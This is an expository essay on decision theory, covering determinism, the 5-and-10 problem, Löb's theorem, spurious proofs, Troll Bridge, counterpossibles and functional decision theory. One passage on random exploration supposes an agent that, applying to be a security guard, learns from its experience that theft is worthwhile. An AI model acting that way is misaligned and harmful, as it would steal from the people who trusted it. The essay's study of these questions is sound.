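In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) defends causal decision theory against Elga's argument by treating the laws as a kind of predictor. An agent's confidence about her own choice can change how her options compare, as it does for the traveller in Damascus. Fusco uses this to challenge Elga's assumption that the agent must start from the same credences in both problems and evaluate each by subjunctive supposition. If she is right, the proof still rules out a single fixed method of supposing, but a causal decision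 theorist doesn't need one.

### Denying that there is a decision, or that the past is out of reach

Some causal decision theorists say that Suzie has no decision to make. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent facing a predictor who cannot be wrong can't consistently think that both of her acts are open. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that determinists could then never consistently think that more than one act is open, which is the view that Kapitan and Pereboom reject. Joyce argues more narrowly that an agent does not face a real choice if she describes her problem using states of the world that each entail one act. Suzie has to describe her problem this way because her payoffs depend on those states. She can still decide whether to carry an umbrella, because "rain" and "no rain" entail nothing about what she will do.

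Sandgren and Williamson object to both versions with the case of an agent who has three acts and knows that the past rules out exactly one of them, but not which. The first act pays $100 in the one case where the past rules it out, and otherwise nothing. Each of the other two pays $10 whenever the past allows it. Two acts are always open to her, so even Joyce should agree that she has a choice, and she would clearly be foolish to choose the first act for the $100. A theory that gives no advice here is missing something, and one that counts the $100 may wrongly recommend the first act.

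Ahmed has a different answer to people who exempt deterministic agents. He replaces the deterministic laws with laws of chance that give Suzie's choice an 80 per cent probability of matching the past as before. The first bet now wins $3 or loses $1, and the second wins $1 or loses $3. Causal decision theory still recommends the first, which loses 20 cents on average, over the second, which gains 20 cents. This version shows that the problem doesn't need strict determinism, but it is less damaging to the theory because the first bet can now win without a broken law, and people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accept this kind of average loss.

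Another response is that Suzie does influence the past. On one theory, A causes B if the two remain correlated when an agent is free to bring about A directly. Suzie's hand movement would then be a cause of the ancient state of the world, and causal decision theory would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed thinks that a theory on which every human act affects the distant past is no longer about causation. Elga reports that Adam Bales makes a similar suggestion about the laws, relying on the Humean view of them.

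### Ignoring outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson keep causal decision theory but change what goes into the calculation. In their example, Simone is 99 per cent confident in a proposition about the past, and knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet on it. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses her $10 if it is false. On the ordinary causal calculation, the bet is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, although the only outcome of betting that the laws allow is losing $10.

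They grant that Simone would have won the car if she had bet in the case where the proposition is true. They argue that this fact is irrelevant to her decision, because she knows that it could come about only through a violation of the laws. Their *Selective Causal Decision Theory* therefore works in three steps:

1. For each act, cross out the states of the world in which she knows that the act would break a law.
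2. Adjust her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the expected value as usual.

For Bet 1, Suzie crosses out the case where P is true, which leaves a loss of $1. For Bet 2, she crosses out the case where P is false, which leaves a gain of $1. The theory therefore recommends Bet 2. An ordinary determinist crosses out nothing, because she believes that one of her acts would break a law but doesn't know which.

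It is less clear what to do when Suzie is only 99 per cent confident that an outcome would break a law. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, a high credence or knowledge, but don't choose between them. If they require certainty, a tiny doubt switches the recommendation from Bet 2 to Bet 1. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that their theory deals with Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that, as they hope, it always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

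The scientist betting on L needs something more, because she doesn't know which of her acts L rules out. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep the laws in place when she imagines acting differently. One is to read her bet as about the *actual* world. If our world obeys L, that remains true of our world even when she imagines a world with a small miracle, so she would still be wrong to deny it. The other is to use a world with our past, our laws and the different act. Such a world is impossible, so they adopt Daniel Nolan's theory of counterfactuals, which allows impossible worlds. They keep the impossibility as local as they can, so that the rest of the imagined world is orderly.

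Either way, the scientist should endorse L. But neither device is enough for Suzie without the selective rule, because if P stays fixed too, Bet 1 is again better by $9. The rule also matters if a physicist tells the scientist that L, if true, determines that she will not endorse it. She could then endorse L correctly only by breaking a law, so she should deny L even if she is almost sure it is true.

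Dmitri Gallow's "Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking" (2023) also aims to hold both the past and the laws fixed, so that if you had chosen differently, nothing would have broken a law and the universe would have begun in the same way. With both fixed, the simple comparison of payoffs favours endorsing L, but it also favours Bet 1 unless the theory has a further rule for Suzie. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow applies a related diagnosis to agents who know the results of their choices in advance. He argues that some supposed objections to causal decision theory are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition.

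### Assuming that the past allows the act

Kment's agent holds fixed every fact that her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, whatever they are. Instead of asking what would have happened, she evaluates each option *on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts*. If Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false and she loses $1. If Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true and she wins $1. So she should take Bet 2.

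The scientist should normally endorse L, but Kment describes an exception. Suppose her credences are:

- 0.6 that L is true and, with the past, determines that she will deny L;
- 0.1 that L is true and, with the past, determines that she will endorse L;
- 0.3 that L is false and the past leaves both acts open.

To evaluate endorsing L, she drops the first possibility, and the probability that she would be right is then 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent. To evaluate denying L, she drops the second, and the probability is 0.3/0.9, or about 33 per cent. She should therefore deny L, although she is 70 per cent confident in it. Kment finds this conclusion plausible on reflection, and it resembles the advice to the scientist who has talked to the physicist.

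If an agent is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, Kment's rule agrees with evidential decision theory, so in Newcomb's problem she should take only the opaque box. If she is certain that they leave both options open, it agrees with causal decision theory, so she should take both. If she is unsure, the value of each option is a weighted average of the two theories' values. A convinced determinist would therefore follow evidential decision theory in every choice. Someone who finds the case for taking both boxes compelling will think this problem outweighs the benefit of getting Suzie's bets right.

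| Account | Past | Laws | Suzie's bets | The scientist's bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory with Lewis's counterfactuals | Fixed until just before the act | One small violation | Bet 1 | May deny L |
| Causal theory with Dorr's counterfactuals | Slightly different | Fixed | Bet 2 | Endorse L |
| Williamson and Sandgren, with the selective rule | Fixed | Fixed | Bet 2 | Endorse L |
| Kment | Fixed | Fixed | Bet 2 | Usually endorse L |

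### Whether both options can keep the true past and the true laws

No possible world contains our whole past, our laws and an act that the two together rule out. To say what *would* have happened if Suzie had taken the other bet, we must therefore suppose a world where one of our laws fails, a world with a different past, or an impossible world. Pearl's method seems to avoid choosing among these only because its models usually leave out most of the past.

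Before she decides, however, Suzie doesn't know which act the past rules out. She can assume that the past and the laws allow Bet 1 and work out what follows, then do the same for Bet 2. One of these assumptions is false, but neither conflicts with anything she knows, so she doesn't have to imagine that a law she accepts fails or that an event she remembers never happened. Kment's rule and evidential decision theory both work this way. They let her treat both options as possible in the sense of Kapitan's contingency condition, though not in the sense that concerns an incompatibilist.

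The method stops working when Suzie becomes certain of her choice. If she is certain that she will take Bet 2, she is also certain that the past rules out Bet 1. Kment's rule then requires an expected value conditional on something she gives credence 0, and the selective rule requires her to cross out the only state she still believes in. Both rules have the same 0/0 problem as evidential decision theory. An agent that has proved it will take the ten-dollar bill is in the same position and needs another way to value the five-dollar bill.

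## How knowing one's own choice can corrupt the comparison of options

An agent that is certain it will take the five-dollar bill can't use conditional credences to discover its mistake. It needs a value for taking the ten, but the formula gives 0/0 for any option the agent is certain it won't take. The same problem may seem harmless for an agent that is certain it will take the ten, because that agent takes the larger bill anyway.

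A programmer could patch the formula so that it returns some arbitrary number, say 0, whenever the division fails. An agent that is certain it will take the five then values the five at 5 and the ten at 0, so it takes the five and its certainty proves correct. An agent that is certain it will take the ten values the ten at 10 and the five at 0, so it takes the ten and also proves correct. Neither agent ever takes the option it values at 0, so neither observes anything that counts against that value.

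Agents that learn from experience can have the same trouble. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that faces the banknotes repeatedly and takes its estimates from a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Suppose that one trader owns most of the wealth and bets that if the agent takes the ten, it will get less than five dollars. The agent reads the market's estimates and takes the five. The market then cancels the bet because the agent did not take the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. This is a worst case rather than a forecast of how these markets usually behave, but the method does not rule it out.

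### An agent that searches for proofs

The main example in Demski and Garrabrant uses no probabilities at all. The agent, A, looks for mathematical proofs about what each bill would bring, and the universe, U, pays out whatever amount A picks. Slightly reworded, the two programs are:

```
U:
  if A() = 10, return 10
  if A() = 5, return 5

A:
  for a fixed time, search for proofs of statements of the form
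     "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y",
     where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
  if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
  otherwise, return 10
```

Here A() and U() stand for the outputs of the two programs. Each program can refer to its own text and the other's, using the trick that lets a program contain its own code.

If the search lasts long enough, A always returns 5, even though U's text shows that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. This is surprising because x is smaller than y in that statement, so proving it doesn't make A return 5. One would expect the search to run out of time and A to return 10 by default.

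### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". Löb showed that if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself, even though the conditional means only that any proof of P in the system would be correct. For example, if the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, as Gödel had already shown.

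The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the system can prove □P → P, and let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P".

1. If S is provable, the system can prove S and can also prove that S is provable. Together these give it a proof of P.
2. So if S is provable, P is provable, and by our assumption P is then true.
3. But "if S is provable, then P" is S itself, so the system has just proved S.
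4. Since S is provable, P follows.

### The spurious proof

Now let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A finds the proof and, because 5 is greater than 0, returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10. In standard logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
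5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so A's proof system can carry it out and prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. A finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More generally, a *spurious counterfactual* is a wrong claim about what an untaken option would bring, which can be formally derived only because the option is not taken. A rejects the ten because it can prove that the ten would bring nothing, and it can prove this because it rejects the ten. Further reasoning doesn't help A, since P is true and no correct proof will contradict it.

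*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* shows the flaw more quickly by reducing A's first instruction to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". By Löb's theorem, an agent with that instruction can prove that it will take the $5, so it does. The instruction is flawed because a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it.

A false supposition can also make an option look good. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) considers agents that take an action only after proving that it would achieve their goal. If such an agent could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that the action would achieve the goal, since any conclusion follows from a false supposition.

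A's system can also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", directly from the text of U. This is compatible with "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" because A() is not 10. Only one of the two statements gives the value of taking the ten, and logic alone doesn't determine which. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to the design's use of the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", and finds it unsurprising that this has limits. That diagnosis seems right, but it leaves the counterfactual "if" undefined. Since A provably returns 5, "A returns 10" contradicts mathematics. The agent therefore needs a *counterlogical*, a counterfactual with a logically impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein call these counterpossibles and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs them.

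### What the result depends on

If A's search stops before it reaches the spurious proof, A returns 10, so an agent that searches for less time does better in this problem.

The result also depends on how A is written. It returns 5 if it finds a proof, and 10 only if it finds none. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent built to act on one particular statement is no longer trying to maximise anything. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" on this point and describe a fairer agent, which accepts any proof about the payoffs of the two bills and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on the order in which it finds proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the legitimate proof is very short.

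Searching shorter proofs first stops protecting the agent when the universe is harder to predict. Suppose U computes the payment for taking the ten with a million-step calculation that always returns 10. A genuine proof has to establish the result of that calculation, but a spurious proof may be shorter because it needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the ten.

A better rule is to take the option with the highest payoff that the agent can prove. A spurious proof that the ten pays nothing then does no harm, provided the agent also proves that it pays 10. A spurious proof that the five pays more than 10 would do harm, but an agent that acted on it would get only 5, which would make the proved statement false. If the system proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof. This rule works for the banknotes, but the agent must be able to prove what its options would bring,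 which is rarely possible outside very simple worlds.

The proof is about a rule for evaluating options that people evidently don't use, so it doesn't show that people are liable to take the five. *5 and 10* gives an informal version of the reasoning: suppose I choose the five; I care only about money; so the five must be more money than the ten; so I should choose the five. This would convince nobody, because people know what banknotes are worth without first asking which one they would choose.

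### Adding a little uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the agent less sure of itself often doesn't remove the trouble. A program may know its own code perfectly, but it can't know that its hardware will run the code correctly. Even with this doubt, an agent that is 95 per cent sure that it faces the simple banknote problem can still derive the spurious statement within that 95 per cent.

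Uncertainty removes the 0/0, but the number that replaces it may be absurd. In an example from Rob Bensinger, an agent almost always takes the left path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent, and insanity subtracts 1,000. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-million chance of damage that would send the agent right, and that it never goes right otherwise. Conditional on going right, it is certainly insane, so the right path has an expected value of 10 − 1,000 = −990, and the agent goes left.

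The figure of −990 is the correct forecast for an onlooker who sees the agent turn right. But it is not what a healthy agent would get by choosing the right path, and the agent will never correct this error, because going left keeps the forecast true. This agent meets Pereboom's openness condition, which requires only that a deliberator not be certain what she will do, so the condition is too weak to guarantee a sensible comparison.

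### The rule against proving one's own action

A more drastic repair prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Before it compares its options, the agent looks for proofs about its own action and follows the *chicken rule*, under which it takes any option it proves it will not take.

If an agent with this rule proved that it would not take the ten, it would take the ten, and its system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof. In this way the agent is a little like the box that flashes the opposite light to the one predicted.

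The rule stops the spurious argument at step 2. If the agent proves P, it returns 5, unless it has also proved that it won't take the ten, in which case it returns 10. To rule out that case, its system would have to prove that it cannot prove some statement. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, this would mean proving its own consistency, which a consistent system can't do. So the system can't prove that P is true if P is provable, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

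Under this rule, the agent can't know its choice until it makes it. The rule keeps every option a serious possibility, as Levi wanted, by making the agent take any option it proves it won't take. If an error in its axioms let it prove that it would not step off a cliff, it would step off. The guarantee that this won't happen depends on the axioms being correct.

The same idea works with probabilities. If an agent takes any option that it has a credence of 0 in taking, it never has to divide by 0. If it does the same for any credence below some small number ε, it also avoids relying on estimates for things it almost never does. A closely related method is to choose at random now and then.

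### Trying options at random

In *random exploration*, the agent takes each option with some small probability ε, whatever it thinks of the option. If it faces the banknotes repeatedly, it will sometimes take the ten and see the result. Garrabrant's market then no longer cancels every bet about the ten, so the rich trader loses money. Garrabrant reports that the agent comes to take the ten on all but a small proportion of occasions, which depends on ε.

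The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Exploring can be dangerous. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a disastrous option at each decision has about a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once in a thousand decisions. Exploration also provides the wrong data whenever other people respond to what the agent is likely to do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone too honest to steal. He may not predict a theft that happens only as random exploration, or he may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, so the agent could conclude from its experience that theft is worthwhile. But if it began to steal regularly, he would see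 that in the code and would not trust it.

Garrabrant gives a case with the structure of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. Suppose the reward is $100 multiplied by p, the predictor's credence that the agent will take the five. On any exploring occasion, p is the same whichever bill comes up:

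- Taking the five: 5 + 100p.
- Taking the ten: 10 + 100p.

Taking the ten always looks $5 better, so the agent learns to take it. The predictor learns this too, p falls close to 0, and the agent earns about $10 a round. An agent that reliably took the five would earn about $105.

Garrabrant counts this as a failure of exploration. A causal decision theorist could reply that the agent has learned the right thing, since on each occasion its act has no effect on the prediction. Exploration doesn't settle that dispute, because the agent learns from exploration what happens when it acts unpredictably, and the two sides disagree about whether that is what it needs to know.

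### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a further problem that several of these repairs don't solve. An agent wants to get across a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and wading across is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic.

In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and takes the option with the highest provable payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematicians believe it is inconsistent, so the bridge looks safe. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

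1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Wading is worth 0, so the agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. By retracing its own steps, its system can prove that it crosses. The system therefore proves two different payoffs, which is a contradiction.
4. So arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. The agent's system can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem C is provable.
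6. The agent compares −10 with 0 and wades.

Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to its wading, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

A worse result comes from a version with probabilities, in which the agent gives credence 0 to anything its logic refutes. If its credence in either option is 0, it takes that option, which is the chicken rule again. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected value, and wades if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its credence in crossing was 0.

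Suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing brings −10, and the agent wades.

The size of the penalty makes no difference. If the penalty were only a millionth of a unit, crossing would be worth the risk as long as the chance of getting over safely was more than about one in ten million. The agent still refuses, because it is certain that there will be an explosion if it crosses.

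Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as a dumb reason. Demski says, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the argument and stop. A simple learning program that never reasons about itself could keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing was high enough.

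### Whether the agent at the bridge reasons badly

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the logical agent's reasoning was sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will explode. Demski partly accepts this defence for an agent that acts only on proofs. He rejects it for the agent that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb.

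He compares the mistake to one a chess player might make. She sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she thinks that only weak players endanger their queens, and that a weak player would bungle the next moves, so she concludes that she had better not try. In discussion, Demski concedes that a player may reasonably take a rash-looking move as evidence that she is having a bad day. But he thinks she mustn't reason in a circle, calling the move bad because her later moves would be bad and expecting bad later moves because she made this one.

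Another reader made a distinction that also matters for the cosmic-ray case. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge is right to expect an explosion, but that doesn't make the explosion a consequence the agent should consider while deciding.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a version of the problem without the troll, in which the payoffs are 10, 0 and 5. It attributes the error to reasoning from the supposed action back to its cause, a successful search for a proof, and from there to the inconsistency of arithmetic. This inference is logically valid but runs against the direction of causation. Pearl's method would prevent this inference by cutting the link between the action and whatever produced it, but nobody had a good equivalent of that cut for logical facts.

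A critic pointed out that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does in a tie. Demski replies that we can adjust the troll to match the agent. If the agent crosses when there is a tie, for instance, the troll can count a tie as a dumb reason for crossing too. So changing a default won't protect the agent from every such troll, though adjusting the troll makes the problem look more contrived. Agents of this type still face a dilemma, because without something like the chicken rule they are open to spurious proofs in ordinary problems, and with it they can fall for the argument at the bridge.

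### Whether any real agent has this problem

Demski and Garrabrant say that the problem they study is a confusion about what the consequences of an action *are*, and that agents who know their own actions only make it visible. If so, the problem matters even though no real agent applies a complete proof system to a perfect copy of its own code or meets a troll that inspects the foundations of its arithmetic.

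The objection isn't decisive, because several of the failures don't require complete self-knowledge. The agent at the fork is never quite certain which way it will go, and the agent with the rich trader learns only from its own record. Both go wrong because they value an untaken option by asking what would be true if they were found to have taken it, which an agent can do with only modest self-knowledge.

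Another objection is that an agent that already knows its decision has nothing left to decide. *clarifying logical counterfactuals* suggests that such a problem is degenerate, and that the only answer to "What should the agent do?" is whatever action the problem's description allows. This is close to Levi's view. It fits the agent that has finished its calculation and is reaching for the ten, but it fits A less well, because A had not decided anything when it began its search. A's knowledge that it would take the five came from the procedure it was using to choose, and a different procedure would have given it ten dollars.

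## Proposals for reasoning about a choice one can prove one will not make

An agent that has proved it will take the ten-dollar bill needs a counterlogical to consider what would have happened if it had taken the five, because supposing that its program returns "five" contradicts what it has proved. Imagining a different past or a broken law of nature doesn't remove the contradiction, because a program's output for a given input depends on neither. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concluded that the theory of counterfactuals such an agent needs "does not yet exist". Since then, some researchers have tried to develop one, while others have looked for a supposition that doesn't contradict anything or for a way to choose without supposing anything.

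### Why every consequence comes out true

On the standard account, we check a counterfactual in the closest possible worlds where its supposition holds. If the supposition is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the supposed consequence fails in none of them and the counterfactual is true whatever it claims. Let A() again be the output of the agent's program and U() the amount the world pays. If A() is provably 10, both of these are true:

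- If A() were 5, U() would be 5.
- If A() were 5, U() would be 1,000,000.

An agent that acted on the second claim would take the five.

Philosophers who accept that all such counterfactuals are true are called *vacuists*. In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) argue against them with a pair of examples they trace to Daniel Nolan (1997). The examples involve squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, and which mathematicians have proved impossible. It seems false that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and true that they wouldn't have. On the standard account, both claims are true.

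In *Counterpossibles*, Timothy Williamson defends the standard account and attributes our contrary intuitions to a fallible rule of thumb. We judge "if A, then B" by supposing A and seeing whether we accept B. If we do, we reject "if A, then not B". The rule works when A is possible, but when A is impossible both conditionals are true, and we wrongly reject one.

A separate paper, also called *Williamson on counterpossibles*, discusses an arithmetical case similar to the agent's. A man who answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7 misremembers his answer as "13". It seems false that he would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson replies that such examples fail when we think them through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and by continuing to subtract we would reach 0 = 1. Someone with no right answers would then have one right answer. The agent faces the same difficulty, because if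 it keeps the rest of arithmetic while supposing that A() is 5, it can derive anything.

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, sets out a way to derive the vacuist view from a definition of necessity that Williamson favours:

1. A claim is necessary if and only if it would be true whatever else were true.
2. If A is impossible, "not A" is necessary, so "not A" would be true if A were true.
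3. A would also be true if A were true.
4. A and "not A" together entail everything, so everything would be true if A were true.

Torza points out that this definition doesn't fit well with the rule of thumb. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. To check this with the definition, we have to ask, among other things, whether Hesperus would be Phosphorus if it were not Phosphorus. If we followed the rule of thumb, we would say no and wrongly conclude that the identity is not necessary. The same reasoning would make every truth seem contingent. Torza suggests that people reject inconsistent pairs of claims only when the supposition is consistent, so they can accept both "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" when A is impossible.

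Torza's rule makes it easier for a vacuist to explain how we reason, but it doesn't help someone choosing between banknotes. An agent that followed the rule could accept both that taking the five would bring five dollars and that it would not. A vacuist can reply that the agent shouldn't use counterfactuals for this choice and should value its options some other way.

### Adding impossible worlds

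Nolan's remedy was to add impossible worlds to the possible ones. A counterfactual with an impossible supposition is then false if its consequent fails in some of the closest impossible worlds where the supposition holds. Berto and colleagues give a simple version:

- At a possible world, the usual rules of logic settle whether a complex sentence is true.
- At an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence directly, so "P and Q" can be true while P is false.
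- For each supposition, the model specifies which worlds count as otherwise like ours.

They also discuss a condition that if a supposition is possible, only possible worlds count. With this condition, ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic.

A model with one possible and one impossible world is enough to make a counterlogical false. At the impossible world, let "A() = 5" be true and "U() = 1,000,000" be false. It is then false that the agent would get a million dollars if A() were 5. But we could just as easily have made both sentences true there. The model shows how counterlogicals can differ in truth value, but the agent can't use it to find out which ones are true.

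The agent also needs to infer that if A() were 5, then U(), which returns the same value as A(), would be 5. This inference would be guaranteed if the consequences of a supposition always included everything that follows from them logically. Berto and colleagues reject that principle for impossible suppositions. In classical logic, any contradiction entails every other, so the principle would imply that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. But without the principle, nothing guarantees the agent's inference about U(). The agent needs to keep some inferences and drop others, and under this semantics the person who builds the model chooses which.

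*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) tries to preserve more logic by dividing impossible worlds into layers. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but "gold has atomic number 50" is not a logical contradiction, so the paper places it in a world that breaks a metaphysical law but obeys classical logic, where we can conclude that gold would still be a metal. Only logical contradictions require "anti-logical" worlds, where the model assigns truth values arbitrarily. In an extended version of the system, there is always at least one world in which to evaluate a counterfactual, so no counterfactual is true merely because there are no such worlds.

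It isn't clear which layer the agent's supposition, "A() = 5", belongs to. It does not contradict itself in the way that "P and not P" does, so it might be true in a world that obeys classical logic. But the axioms of arithmetic and the text of the program together prove that A() = 10, so in that world either an axiom would have to fail or the program would have to be different, and the logic doesn't determine which. If the supposition belongs in an anti-logical world instead, the truth values there are arbitrary. In both cases, someone still has to specify the payoff for choosing 5.

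### Supposing a different output

*Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. To imagine a different choice, the agent supposes that this function returns a different output, changes everything that depends on the output, and leaves the rest alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain what they call *subjunctive dependence*. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048, both show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causal dependence, so if someone in Paris writes down what one calculator shows, her note depends on the sum too. It doesn't include coincidences. If both calculators happen to be pink, we have no reason to imagine one changing colour when the other does.

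The rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = arg max over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P gives the agent's credences, x is what it has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the outputs of computations. The agent's model has a variable for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. For each option a, the agent uses Pearl's "do" operation to set this variable to a, then recalculates everything that depends on it. Causal decision theory instead applies the operation to the agent's physical act.

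In Newcomb's problem, both the agent's act and the prediction depend on the output of her decision procedure. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, changing both together gives the same values as evidential decision theory, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, so she takes only the opaque box. The two theories disagree, however, about a case called the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist who treats smoking as evidence of the lesion refrains. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't predict her decision by modelling her reasoning. If p is her credence that she will die of cancer, it is the same for both options:

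- Smoking: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.
- Refraining: (1 − p) × 1,000,000.

The theory handles the banknotes easily if, in G, the payment depends on the program's output. Setting the output to "five" gives a payment of 5, and setting it to "ten" gives 10. The calculation doesn't use the agent's credence about what it will do, so the agent never has to divide by 0.

### Where the dependence comes from

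The theory doesn't explain how to find the graph G. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operation that would take any logical sentence and update the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which that sentence is true, but they could not define it, so they make the graph an input to the theory. Pearl showed how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a comparable method for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call the lack of one "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

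In the banknote problem, a person can draw the graph by seeing where U's text uses A(). Demski and Garrabrant considered drawing the graph most of the task. It is harder when other programs resemble the agent's. If we imagine the agent choosing differently, we should presumably also imagine a different output from a copy of its program written in another programming language. It is less clear what to imagine about a program that reaches the same answer by different reasoning, or one that agrees with the agent in most decisions.

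Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, although that supposition may be contradictory. They also argue that an agent doesn't need a general account of impossible suppositions, only answers to narrow questions, such as how a prediction of its choice would change if it chose differently. People can often answer these when they notice that someone is predicting them.

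The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent that hasn't yet proved what it will do. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician can suppose it is false without contradicting anything she knows. An agent that has proved what it will do, and then supposes it does something else, is more like someone supposing that 5 + 7 is 13. Mathematicians do suppose things they expect to refute, but they do so to reach a contradiction, and they stop once they reach it.

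Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says we have no good model of supposing something impossible. If the agent may infer whatever follows mathematically from the impossible supposition "my procedure recommends both boxes", it can infer that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

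The graph partly avoids this objection. The agent sets one variable and recalculates the variables that depend on it, without deriving every mathematical consequence. But it must ignore any proof that the variable has a different value. Schwarz argues that the agent's revised credences would violate the laws of probability, because they would give probability 1 both to basic arithmetic and to a claim that contradicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of Joyce's in support of their theory, but the theorem requires coherent probabilities, so Schwarz doubts that it applies.

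He also asks what happens to the procedure's outputs in *other* decisions. If a procedure that always takes the larger sum had taken the five today, we might imagine that it made one exception or that it always prefers smaller sums, and the graph has to specify which. If the other outputs change too, the agent may choose an option in this problem because of the benefits of choosing differently in another.

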